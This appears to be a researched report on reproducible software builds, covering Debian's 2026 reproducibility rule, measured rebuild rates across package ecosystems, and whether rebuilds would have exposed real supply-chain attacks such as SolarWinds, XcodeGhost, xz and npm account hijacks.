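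On Debian, the difference that changed the ID may no longer be in the package, because build scripts move debugging information into a separate package after the linker has computed the ID. If the debugging information differed between builds, the main package's ID also differs, even though the package no longer contains the data that changed it. Debian's rebuilding service doesn't compare the debugging packages, so the cause doesn't appear in its diffoscope logs either. Paul Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, conceded this in May 2026.

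### Testing under variation and rebuilding what Debian ships

Debian's older testing service builds each package twice under different conditions. It can expose problems with file order by using disorderfs, a file system that shuffles directory listings. Varying the builds also uncovers faults unrelated to security. In April 2025, Santiago Vila asked for the second build to skip each package's own tests, and someone replied on the mailing list that the service's operators planned to do this after the next release. Lamb (2026) reported in *free software activities in january 2026* that the scientific package metpy left out some of its files when the tests did not run.

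The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, has been running since late 2024. It uses rebuilderd, a program that kpcyrd began in 2019 and that also works for Arch Linux, Fedora and Tails. For each package, the service goes through these steps:

1. rebuilderd finds the published package and passes its .buildinfo file to a program named debrebuild.
2. A second program, debootsnap, obtains the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and other packages that the .buildinfo file lists, including old versions that Debian no longer distributes.
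3. mmdebstrap installs them as a minimal Debian system, separate from the machine's own.
4. sbuild builds the package inside that system.
5. rebuilderd compares the result with the published file.

Debian's developers designed the .buildinfo format in 2014, but it doesn't record the whole environment. Debian's release team keeps a list of differences that it expects between the official build machines and a rebuilder, including the time, the processor model and number of cores, the kernel version, the file system and the order of files. A few differences are in software, because the .buildinfo file omits the package manager apt and the encryption program openssl, and the rebuilder installs them only if the package requires them. The rebuild therefore also has some unplanned variation.

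The two services give different percentages, and neither is always higher. For forky, the code name of the next release, Debian 14, Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible under variation on ordinary 64-bit PCs. Another 3.3% built but differed, and 0.9% failed to build at all. On the same type of processor, reproduce.debian.net had recreated 97.2% of forky's packages in May 2026. For trixie, released in 2025, the order is reversed: Reproducible Builds gives 96.9% under variation, while Levsen gives 95.6% for the files that Debian ships. (The two services also count differently. The newer one keeps a separate total for packages that contain no machine code and are the same for every processor.)

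Forky's result is easier to explain, since variation exposes faults, such as storing the build directory's path in the package, that don't matter when the rebuilder uses the recorded environment. The reverse can happen when a published package was built with older tools. Suppose somebody fixes a documentation generator that used to write random identifiers. The variation test uses the fixed version for both of its builds, which now match. But the published package still contains random identifiers from the old generator, and no rebuild will match it until Debian builds the package again.

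Before the release of Debian 10 in 2019, Packt Hub reported that 92.8% of source packages were reproducible in tests, but that Levsen expected only 54% for the release itself. Levsen got the lower figure by looking for published files that appeared in at least two .buildinfo files, meaning that two builds had produced the same result. The other 46% therefore include packages that nobody had confirmed, even if they could have been reproduced.

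Some developers call the newer test "easy" because it varies the build conditions so little. Gevers accepts that the older one is a stress test, but says users need to know whether the binaries *they* use can be reproduced. For security, Gevers is right, because only the newer test checks the published file.

### The rule of May 2026

In 2017 Debian updated its policy manual to say that packages *should* build reproducibly. Changing *should* to *must* would have made every unreproducible package a violation. According to the Debian Wiki, there were more than 1,250 such packages in October 2018, and Debian would have had to fix or remove them all at once.

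The release team got around this by restricting new packages and new versions. Developers upload packages to a collection called unstable. Software then moves those that qualify to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. On 10 May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, the software had started holding back new packages that reproduce.debian.net cannot recreate, as well as new versions that would make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay in testing and still receive updates. The number of unreproducible packages in testing can fall as people fix them, but should rise only through exceptions.

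Gevers added in a later message that a maintainer who can't fix a package may file a request for an exception with the release team and explain why. The team can also exempt whole groups of packages, as it did in May for the special packages that make up Debian's installer, and it can ignore the results for particular processor types. Levsen says unreproducible packages do not yet count as having a release-critical bug, so Debian won't remove them automatically.

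Levsen's slides of 9 May, the day the rule took effect, give these figures for forky:

| Packages for | Recreated | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| all processors (no machine code) | 98.3% | 419 |
| amd64 (ordinary 64-bit PCs) | 97.2% | 512 |
| arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| armhf (32-bit ARM) | 97.1% | 507 |
| i386 (32-bit PCs) | 97.0% | 523 |
| ppc64el (IBM Power) | 91.1% | 531 |
| riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |

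The low rates for ppc64el and riscv64 are probably misleading. Failures can't account for the missing 9% or so, because ppc64el had almost the same number of failures as i386, and riscv64 had far fewer. More likely, the service had not finished rebuilding most of the missing packages. The service did not yet cover two other processor types, s390x and loong64, though it added loong64 later that month.

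Progress since then has been gradual. In June 2026, a new version of the installer package could be reproduced for the first time, and kpcyrd noticed that the standard container image of Debian unstable had become completely reproducible. Reproducible Builds' report for that month mentions both, along with a demonstration of a computer that installs only packages that several rebuilders have confirmed. The remaining few hundred failures will take longer to fix. The day after the announcement, Levsen (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team (Debian)* that it would be "a few more years" before every package in a Debian release was reproducible on all the processor types the release supports.

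### What the rule does not check

The rule applies only to packages entering testing, so it doesn't cover security updates for the current stable release. Those updates have some of the lowest rates in Levsen's slides. On amd64, the service had recreated 82.7% of trixie's security updates. Only 15 source packages failed, but users are urged to install security updates quickly, so a backdoor in one would spread fast.

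A successful rebuild may also stop being repeatable. In May 2026 a developer known as cen noticed that Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the search program grep as reproducible, while cen's own rebuild of it failed. The build downloads translations from a website, and these had changed in the meantime. cen suggested that rebuilderd should repeat successful rebuilds at growing intervals. The early match is still good evidence that the build server was not compromised, but someone who tries to confirm the match a year later may be unable to.

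The rule also doesn't examine the source, so a package passes even if someone has added malicious code to Debian's source package. Lucas Nussbaum's service debaudit partly addresses this problem by checking whether the source package is faithful to the material it came from, according to a Reproducible Builds report for March 2026 reposted on longform.social. It addresses changes made while somebody was preparing the package, but can't help if the original program was already malicious.

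The toolchain has the same problem. The rebuilder installs the compiler package named in the .buildinfo file, so if Debian's copy of GCC contained Thompson's backdoor, the files would still match and the package would move into testing. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make this objection in a paper that the project's June report summarises. They propose recording which files a build opens, so that outsiders can verify that it used the intended tools. Such a record could expose a build that used a different compiler, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the intended compiler.

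## Measured rebuild rates in other software collections

Debian's rebuilding service can recreate about 97% of the packages for the next release, but Debian builds those packages itself, records how it did so, and has been fixing bugs for more than a decade. Researchers have since measured other collections, with results from under 10% to over 90%, partly because they counted differently. A rebuild can fail because nobody can find the source, because the build no longer runs, or because it runs but produces a file different from the published one. Only a different file can point to tampering, but all three failures leave the published file unchecked.

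### One experiment, several rates

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, collected 12,180 recent releases of popular packages from PyPI, the Python registry. They set aside 1,731 releases that contain compiled machine code, which their two rebuild tools do not attempt, and ran both tools on the other 10,449. One tool is macaron, from Oracle, and the other is OSS Rebuild, from Google. Each looks for the project's source repository and the right revision, works out the build commands and runs them. Dietrich and White then compared the hash of the result with that of the published wheel, the ready-to-install file that most Python users download. The attempts with macaron ended like this:

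| Outcome | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository or revision not found | 1,401 | 13.4% |
| Build failed | 1,942 | 18.6% |
| Built, but no comparable wheel to check against | 470 | 4.5% |
| Built, output different | 5,544 | 53.1% |
| Built, output identical | 1,092 | 10.5% |

Nearly half of the failed builds stopped while macaron was still installing the tools and libraries they needed.

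The percentage of packages that "reproduce" depends on what one divides the identical wheels by:

| Identical wheels as a share of | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| releases the tool managed to build | 1,092 of 7,106 = 15.4% | 1,131 of 5,908 = 19.1% |
| releases it tried to build | 1,092 of 10,449 = 10.5% | 1,131 of 10,449 = 10.8% |
| all releases collected | 1,092 of 12,180 = 9.0% | 1,131 of 12,180 = 9.3% |

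Dietrich and White report the first row, in which OSS Rebuild looks clearly better. The tools are almost equal in the second row, because OSS Rebuild's lead came mostly from building fewer packages. The first row is relevant to whether Python builds are deterministic, and the last row to a user's chance of being able to check a popular package with these tools.

These rates also depend on how well the rebuild tools work. OSS Rebuild failed to rebuild 343 releases because it looked for a folder under a slightly different spelling, such as "Pygments" instead of "pygments". A tool can also choose the wrong source. For version 1.5.2 of the testing library freezegun, macaron chose the revision that had started the release process. The project had updated its version number in a later revision, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead.

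### Why central builders do better

The largest of these experiments found a much higher rate. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) used 17 snapshots of nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS, dating from July 2017 to April 2023. They ran 709,816 package builds and compared the results, bit for bit, with the files the NixOS build service had produced at the time. In every snapshot, more than 99% of the packages still built. The share with identical output rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023.

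The one large interruption to the rise came in June 2020, when an update to the Python installer pip changed how it compiled files, and only 6% of the Python packages in nixpkgs remained reproducible. By April 2023 the figure for Python was 98%. Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, while Haskell packages stagnated at around 60%.

The Python figure is much higher than the 15% to 19% that Dietrich and White found on PyPI. A likely explanation is that NixOS built its copies on its own servers, from recipes that name every dependency, and the researchers rebuilt them from the same recipes, while anyone rebuilding a PyPI wheel has to guess how the developer built it. The samples and years also differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

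An experiment by Solarin and colleagues supports this explanation. They took packages from four registries and built each package twice with their own tool. In each registry, between 93% and 100% of the pairs were identical, so most of these builds are deterministic in a fixed environment.

The nixpkgs figure of over 99% shows how well packages build when someone has kept everything they need. The researchers took all source code and dependencies from NixOS's archive and left out packages that the archive did not contain, so nobody had to search for source. The archive has never deleted old files, though its operators have discussed doing so.

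The 91% also measures how many packages outsiders can check, not how many are free of tampering. The researchers automatically searched the differing packages for common causes and found build dates in 14.8% of them, while four causes together explained 19.7%. The search found no cause for the remaining packages, about 69,000. Almost all of these differences are probably harmless, but a package backdoored on the build server would be in this group, and the analysis would not single it out. A match can also be misleading, as with the tampered seed in the `strip` experiment, which targeted this same collection.

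Nixpkgs developers made much of the improvement without aiming for it. Malka and colleagues examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible. The developer did not mention reproducibility in 93 of them, and 76 were routine updates to a newer version. NixOS may therefore have benefited from fixes that Debian and others had persuaded the software's original authors to adopt. Monitoring also seems to help. The packages on the minimal installer, which NixOS developers monitor, have stayed above 95% reproducible since May 2019. Malka and Engelen built Lila to extend such monitoring to the whole collection.

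### Working out what a developer did

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest version of 34,005 packages from the registries for Rust, Ruby, Python and JavaScript. Their tool uses only public information and each language's standard build commands. It counts a rebuild as a match if the only differences are in packaging details or in a fixed list of files and fields that they consider harmless. Some packages come with a signed record of the source revision. For packages without one, the results were:

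| Registry | Rebuilt | Matched, of those rebuilt | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It still overstates the registries' rates, because Solarin and colleagues excluded packages without a link to a public repository. Between 15% and 42% of packages have no valid link, depending on the registry. A better tool would raise the rates, though. On a separate set of 600 popular packages, Solarin and colleagues' tool verified 55% and OSS Rebuild verified 26%.

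Rust does best because everyone uses the same packaging program, which writes the source revision into each package. In the full sample, missing source or a failed download stopped 13% to 18% of attempts in every registry. Build failures varied more, from 3% for Rust to 20% for JavaScript. Packages with parts in a compiled language such as C matched much less often, because their output depends on the compiler and its settings.

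Packages with signed records match far more often than packages without them, but when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the record, using it raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Developers who publish such records apparently also build their packages more carefully. The record can also name the wrong revision, for the same reason that macaron built the wrong freezegun.

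The researchers traced why outputs differed for 134 packages. Three causes accounted for 61% of their findings: different versions of build tools or dependencies, changes that a release script made to the source, and extra files that the script generated. For instance, the Python package tidesurf used a translator called Cython to produce C code. The developer used version 3.2.3 and the rebuild used 3.2.6, and the two versions produced different C code. Rerunning the project's original release script helped with only 5 of 210 packages, and even packages that already matched usually failed to build this way.

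Java developers publish most of their libraries on Maven Central. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that writes build instructions on 200 packages drawn at random from the 1,200 most popular. The tool could not get usable repository information for 36 packages, 12 of them because the repository had been deleted or made private. It wrote instructions for 134 packages, of which 40 built at the first attempt and another 58 built after the researchers moved them to a different machine or corrected the Java version. The success rate across all 200 packages was therefore 20% at first and 49% after these changes. The study did not test whether the rebuilt packages matched the published ones.

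They also looked for evidence of how developers had built the published files. Of 1,198 popular packages, 87 had appeared on Maven Central before their source code appeared on GitHub. For 471, GitHub had deleted the details of the relevant automated runs, which it keeps for 90 days. Only two packages had a signed record of their build.

Google and Oracle rebuild popular Java packages and publish the results, but their source sometimes differs from the developer's for the same release. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examined 85 releases where the differences went beyond comments and formatting. Three of the 28 packages involved appeared to come from different revisions. Most of the others contained source code generated during the build, which can differ even when the rebuilder uses the right repository. The networking library Netty stores its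 revision number in a source file, and Google's copy had three more characters of that number than the developer's. A tool that generates text-processing code for the library ST4 put parts of it in a different order on different runs.

### How old packages stop building

Packages that once reproduced can stop doing so, as grep did on Arch Linux. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*. F-Droid is a store that builds open-source Android apps from source and tests whether it can reproduce them. The researchers took 18,904 app versions that had once passed this test, published between September 2018 and February 2026. They recreated F-Droid's build machines from the four Debian releases it used over that period and chose a machine for each app version by its publication date.

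Of these versions, 15,831 (83.7%) still built, and 94% of those still matched bit for bit. About 79% of the original set therefore passed again. Losses were much heavier among older apps, and only about half of those from five years ago could still be tested. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds, and missing source code another 10%.

An Android project usually lists the libraries it needs by name and version. The build tool downloads them and their own dependencies from public registries. If a registry closes or a developer withdraws an old version, the build fails, even though the app's own source is intact. If the project specifies "the latest version", the build may still run but use a newer library, which changes the output. This probably happened to the note-taking app Joplin, where the code from a ZIP file library was different in the rebuilt copy.

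Hassanshahi and colleagues saw the same decay on Maven Central. Their tool failed on 11 packages that an earlier tool had built, and for 10 of them a dependency had disappeared or the build could no longer obtain it.

Central building alone does not prevent this. F-Droid builds centrally and keeps its build instructions, but unlike NixOS, it relies on other people's servers for much of what those instructions require. Nanni and colleagues recommend archiving every dependency along with the source and recording the exact build environment. F-Droid has begun to use archived source code for some apps.

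They also point out that all of the nixpkgs rebuilds took place in 2024, so the packages from 2017 had had seven years to decay and those from 2023 only one. The rise from 69% to 91% may therefore combine real progress with the effects of age, and the data can't separate the two.

The F-Droid figures also have a narrow base, since they leave out 16,263 versions that had failed F-Droid's test and about 45,000 with no result. But whatever the overall rate, the decay matters for security because it makes a new mismatch harder to interpret. When F-Droid retested thousands of old packages in 2021, those from before 2018 no longer matched. Nanni and colleagues suspect that a change in the testing software was partly responsible, but at the time the mismatches would have looked the same as if someone had replaced the files.

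### Ignoring harmless differences

If a rebuilder raised an alarm for every wheel that differed, it would flag most of the PyPI packages in Dietrich and White's experiment, and people would soon ignore the alarms. Several groups therefore clean up the original and rebuilt files in the same way before comparing them, a step they call canonicalisation or normalisation.

Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, measured how much this helps. They used 12,283 Java files that differed from their rebuilds. They had picked releases that contained such files, so their results say how many mismatches a clean-up can remove, not how many Java packages reproduce. With each step they ignored more:

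- OSS Rebuild's clean-up removes differences in the archive itself, such as timestamps, file order and compression. It made 9.5% of the pairs identical.
- Their own extension, Chains-Rebuild, also removes details such as the builder's username, sorts lists, and deletes two files that describe the project and its revision. This raised the share to 24.7%.
- Adding jNorm, which rewrites compiled Java code in a simpler form to hide differences between compiler versions, brought it to 26.9%.

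Almost three quarters of the files still differed. jNorm had matched up to 99% of file pairs in its developers' tests, where only the Java version changed. It matched 30% of the 898 real cases with differences in compiled code and crashed on 17% of those cases.

Another approach translates each package into a database of facts and applies explicit rules about which differences do not matter. *DALEQ* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2025) does this for compiled Java code. The tool records which rules it applied, so a person can check why it accepted a rebuild, and it accepted more rebuilds from the same source than two existing tools did. Dietrich and White adapted the method to Python and tested it only on rebuilds whose source they could match to the published wheel. Of those, the new tool accepted 60% of macaron's and 79% of OSS Rebuild's. Measured against all 10,449 attempts, that is 34% and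 42%, three to four times as many as were identical.

The drawback is that an attacker can use whatever the comparison ignores. An attacker can do little with a false timestamp in an archive, but could do more with some of the differences that Solarin and colleagues treat as harmless. Their list includes METADATA, the file that specifies which other packages a Python package needs. If the comparison skips the whole file, an attacker on the build machine could add one line that makes every user install a malicious package as well, and the rebuild would still count as a match. The list also includes `_version.py`, which normally holds just a version number but can contain any Python code. Solarin and colleagues concede that the list may be too permissive, and they treat a match at this level as evidence that the package came from its source, not as proof that the ignored differences are safe.

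Deleting a file before the comparison carries a similar risk. The revision file that Chains-Rebuild removes does nothing by itself, but an attacker can put harmful content in it if the program's source contains an innocent-looking line that reads the file and acts on its contents. Sharma and colleagues warn generally that a careless clean-up can hide meaningful differences.

Dietrich and White's rules are narrower. The rules still compare the list of required packages after tidying its format, so an added package would show up. They ignore the name of the build tool only if it is on a list of known tools. Dietrich and White also considered that an attacker might forge the labels their tool uses internally, so they made the tool rename such labels and issue a warning. They reviewed the rules by hand and did not prove them correct, so whether the rules ever discard something that affects behaviour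 is a matter of human judgement.

Signatures are easier to handle because nobody has to decide which differences are harmless. An Android app must carry its developer's signature, which a rebuilder cannot produce. But the rebuilder can copy the published signature onto its own build and check whether it is valid. If it is, the rebuild's contents match what the developer signed.

For the other methods, the gain in coverage is much better documented than the loss in security. Both Sharma et al. and Dietrich and White counted how many more packages their tools accept, but neither group planted malicious changes to see how many would get through. Until someone does, it is safer to use these tools to choose which mismatches a person should check first than to trust a package they accept as much as one with an identical hash.

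## Real build compromises and whether a rebuild would have exposed them

People discovered several real attacks on the path from source code to download by noticing odd behaviour, suspicious files or unexpected releases, not by rebuilding the software. For the cases below, most of the technical reports are detailed enough to infer what an independent rebuild would have shown. The answer depends on whether the attacker controlled the build server, the developer's tools, the project itself or a maintainer's account.

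### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during the build

In 2020 SolarWinds sent customers validly signed updates that contained a backdoor, later named SUNBURST. The updates were for Orion, a program that helps large organisations monitor their networks. According to The Hacker News (2021), the intruders first entered the company's network on 4 September 2019 and may have compromised the systems that build and sign Orion as early as that October.

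They planted the backdoor with a separate program, SUNSPOT, which they installed on a build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that took part in the investigation, explains how it worked. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the server booted, and SUNSPOT then went through these steps:

1. Every second, it looked for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that controls the compilation.
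2. When it found one, it read the program's command line from memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
3. If so, it computed the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with a stored value. It also decrypted its own version of the file and checked that hash.
4. If both hashes were right, it saved the original under another name and put the backdoored version in its place before the compiler read it.
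5. It waited for MsBuild.exe to finish, restored the original and deleted the backup.

The file in SolarWinds' repository never changed. The altered copy existed on the build server only while the build was running, so a developer who opened the file afterwards would have seen the original.

Most of SUNSPOT's precautions guarded against a failed build, which developers would have investigated. SUNSPOT altered InventoryManager.cs only if the file's hash matched the expected value, so even an edited comment would have made it leave the file alone. Thompson's compiler also depended on the source text, but a change in the wrong place could make it produce a broken build. The SUNBURST code switched off compiler warnings around itself to keep them out of the build log. SUNSPOT also had a stop signal, probably so that its operators could end it without leaving a source file half-altered.

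FireEye, a security company, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. It might have been caught sooner, since SC Media reports that SolarWinds later found two earlier customer support inquiries that appeared to be related to the attack. SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred of the affected customers seem to have received further malware, which limited the number of people who might have noticed the attack.

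If SolarWinds had rebuilt the same revision on a machine the intruders did not control, the compiler would have read the original InventoryManager.cs, and the result would not have contained the backdoor. Rebuilding on the infected server would not have exposed the backdoor, because SUNSPOT would have interfered again.

If Orion's build was not reproducible, somebody would have had to pick out the backdoor from among harmless differences. That would have been feasible because Orion's code was written in C#, and tools can turn compiled C# back into fairly readable source. CrowdStrike shows a piece of SUNBURST recovered this way next to the attackers' source, and the two are almost the same. In the recovered code, a whole C# class that was missing from the repository would have stood out.

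Customers could not have made this comparison, because Orion's source code was not public. SolarWinds could have, and it has since begun building its software in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results.

### Induc and XcodeGhost: attacks through the developer's tools

SUNSPOT left the compiler alone. Two earlier attacks got into programs through the tools on developers' own computers, as Thompson's did.

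In August 2009, antivirus companies identified Induc, a virus that spread through versions 4 to 7 of Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. When someone started an infected program, the virus looked for Delphi on the computer. According to Bitdefender, it then copied the source file of a standard library, SysConst.pas, added its own code to the copy, compiled the copy and deleted it. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) instead describes the virus as writing into the original source file. Delphi includes the compiled library in every program it builds, so every program the developer built afterwards carried the virus, even though the program's own source code was clean.

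Of the attacks in this section, Induc is the most like Thompson's. Its malicious code was in a binary in the build environment, and reading an infected program's source would not have revealed it. Because the virus wrote itself into a source file, each infected program also had to carry the virus's source text, much like the self-printing program in Thompson's first exercise. But Induc did not alter the compiler, so a developer who compiled the library from its genuine source got a clean library, whereas Thompson's compiler would have inserted the backdoor again. Induc could return only when somebody ran an infected program, though that was likely to happen soon on a Delphi developer's computer.

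Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) says the virus spread unnoticed for several months because it did no damage. It reached ordinary users in legitimate programs, such as the chat client QIP (eWeek, *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*). A 2009 post on EurekaLog, a blog for Delphi developers, describes sending a sample to two antivirus companies. Kaspersky's program soon detected it, but Symantec replied that the file contained no malicious code. The post also warns that simply recompiling the virus with a newer version of Delphi would get it past every antivirus program.

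Comparing files doesn't depend on recognising the virus, so a rebuild with a clean copy of Delphi would have exposed this variant too, provided the build was otherwise reproducible. But the infection was so common that an independent rebuilder's copy of Delphi might also have been infected, and the two files could then have matched.

XcodeGhost followed in 2015. Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps, was about 3 gigabytes, and downloading it from Apple's servers was sometimes very slow in China. Someone posted links on Chinese developer forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that all the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained extra files. One was an object file (compiled code ready for linking) named after an Apple system library, CoreServices. It was in a folder that Xcode searches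 for such libraries, so the linker added it to every iPhone app the developer built. The code sent details about the phone to the attacker's servers.

Chinese developers raised the alarm on the social network Weibo, after at least two infected apps had passed Apple's review. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* raises the count to more than 39, including versions of WeChat. If developers had checked the signature on their downloaded copy of Xcode before building anything, the check would have revealed the extra files. A signature could therefore have stopped this attack, unlike the one on SolarWinds.

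Palo Alto Networks calls XcodeGhost "compiler malware" and credits Thompson with the idea. XcodeGhost resembles Thompson's attack less than Induc does, because the compiler was genuine and the added file didn't copy itself into anything that builds other software. A developer could get rid of it by replacing the download with Apple's own copy of Xcode.

Rebuilding an infected app with the genuine Xcode would have produced a different file. Once Apple knew of the attack, it removed the apps and began working with developers to rebuild them this way, according to a spokeswoman quoted in iMore's *XCodeGhost malware*. As with Orion, outsiders could not have rebuilt most of the apps because they lacked the source code.

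The music app from the Chinese company NetEase also shows the weakness of describing a build environment by version number alone. The infected version is labeled as built with Xcode 6.4, build 6E35b. A rebuilder could have downloaded that version from Apple and got a mismatch, with nothing in the record to suggest that the two copies of Xcode differed. A recorded hash of the developer's copy would have let the rebuilder identify the cause immediately.

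### xz: a trigger that was only in the release archive

The attacker behind the xz backdoor was one of the project's maintainers. Most Linux distributions use xz, a compression program, and its library liblzma. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how someone using the name Jia Tan spent about three years contributing useful work, winning the original maintainer's trust and gaining the right to change the code. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the two backdoored releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to 24 February and 9 March 2024.

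The attacker divided the backdoor into two parts. The payload was in the public repository, inside two files that looked like test data. Compression programs are tested on damaged and unusual archives, so nobody expected these files to be readable. The trigger was in build-to-host.m4, one of the scripts that prepare a build, and was only in the release archive, the compressed file of source code that Jia Tan made, signed and uploaded for each version. The attacker had altered a genuine script, written plausible comments and raised its version number from 3 to 30.

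Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced what happened when a distribution built the package:

1. The altered script found one of the fake test files and extracted a hidden shell script from it.
2. The hidden script checked the build. It continued only on 64-bit Linux PCs, with GCC and the GNU linker, and only if the build was making a package in the format of Debian or of RPM, which Fedora uses.
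3. If the conditions held, it added a piece of compiled code from the test files to liblzma.

Debian and Fedora connect sshd, the server program for remote logins, to another system component, which in turn loads liblzma. The backdoor then replaced the function that checks a user's key, so anyone with the attacker's key could run commands on the machine.

Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that remote logins on Debian's unstable version used a lot of processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Debian went back to an older version of the affected package on 28 March, and Red Hat confirmed the next day that test versions of Fedora had shipped the backdoor.

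An ordinary rebuild would not have exposed the backdoor. Debian had used the release archive as its source, so the archive was the *s* in *B(s, e)*. Every rebuilder who repeated Debian's build would have run the trigger, compiled the same backdoor into liblzma and reported a match. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes the same point about builds that start from a compromised archive. Dietrich lists xz among the attacks that motivate rebuilding and says that a second, uncompromised build would produce a different binary, but for xz this is true only if the second build starts from different source code.

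Comparing xz's archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, since the repository did not contain it. But a mismatch does not by itself prove tampering. Malka explains that maintainers often add files on purpose, such as manuals or ready-made configuration scripts, to spare users some build steps. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) concludes that if the archive doesn't match one made from the source code, the user can be sure that somebody tampered with it. That would follow if projects made their archives reproducibly, as the database project PostgreSQL does. The altered script in xz's archive was the kind of file people expect to find there, so a reviewer who saw it in the comparison would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

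Many packages have this gap between archive and repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository, and the origin of the code was unclear for 9 others.

Malka proposes comparing the finished binaries instead. The distribution builds xz from both the maintainer's archive and GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository. If the maintainer added only manuals and ready-made scripts to the archive, the two copies of liblzma should be identical. They were identical for a clean version of xz. They were also identical when Malka tried the backdoored version 5.6.1 on NixOS, because the hidden script does nothing outside a Debian or RPM build. After Malka set a variable that imitates an RPM build, the copies differed. The one from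 the maintainer's archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained functions known from the backdoor.

The test therefore failed to detect the tampered archive on NixOS, though NixOS users' copies did not contain the backdoor. If the two builds had otherwise matched on Debian or Fedora, as they did on NixOS, the test should have revealed the tampering there as soon as version 5.6.0 arrived, about a month before Freund reported the backdoor.

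An attacker who expected such a comparison could also put the trigger in the repository. The archive would then match the repository, and all the builds would match each other. But the trigger would be in the project's public history, where other developers might read it, and Jia Tan seems to have wanted to avoid that. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a defence that works in both cases, which is to prevent the compilation step from reading test files.

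Malka's method also assumes that the suspect copy of xz cannot interfere with the second build, although distributions use xz to unpack the source code of other programs. In 2025 Malka thought such an attack would probably be extremely complex. The strip experiment, which Malka and colleagues published in 2026, makes the assumption look less safe.

### Stolen accounts on npm

Someone who has a maintainer's npm password doesn't need to interfere with a build, because npm accepts finished packages. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios this way. Axios is a very popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. Its maintainer, Jason Saayman, described how he was deceived in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing chat workspace with fake profiles,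 and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his system was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of his computer and, with it, his npm login.

The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC. It differed from a genuine release in requiring an extra package, plain-crypto-js, which the attackers had uploaded the day before. *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026), from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, explains that this package was designed to run its payload after installation. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

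*axios npm hijack*, an anonymous write-up, says that no revision, version tag or GitHub release corresponds to either hijacked version. If so, a rebuilder would have had no matching source to build from. In such cases, Solarin and colleagues' tool uses the last revision before the upload. It would have built axios without the dependency plain-crypto-js, so its list of required packages would have differed from the one in the uploaded package. The comparison would have to include that list to catch the difference, and some methods for removing harmless differences would skip it.

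A user's computer could also have blocked the malicious versions with a much simpler check that required no building, by rejecting any version of axios that lacked the usual signed record. Datadog Security Labs reports that the genuine version 1.14.0 came from the project's automated release process, while the attacker uploaded the malicious versions directly.

Shai-Hulud, a family of worms, automates the theft. It first appeared in September 2025, according to the security company Sygnia, cited in IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how the worms spread. When a developer installs an infected package, a script in it runs automatically and searches the computer for passwords and access keys. If the worm finds publishing keys, it uses them to release infected versions of that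 developer's packages, and the process repeats when another developer installs one of those.

A variant called ChainDrop spread in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a much higher figure. Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, counts 444 and says that the worm left no trace in the repository. If so, a rebuild from the repository would have produced clean packages and exposed the difference. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that a known Shai-Hulud payload turned up in four more npm releases in early September.

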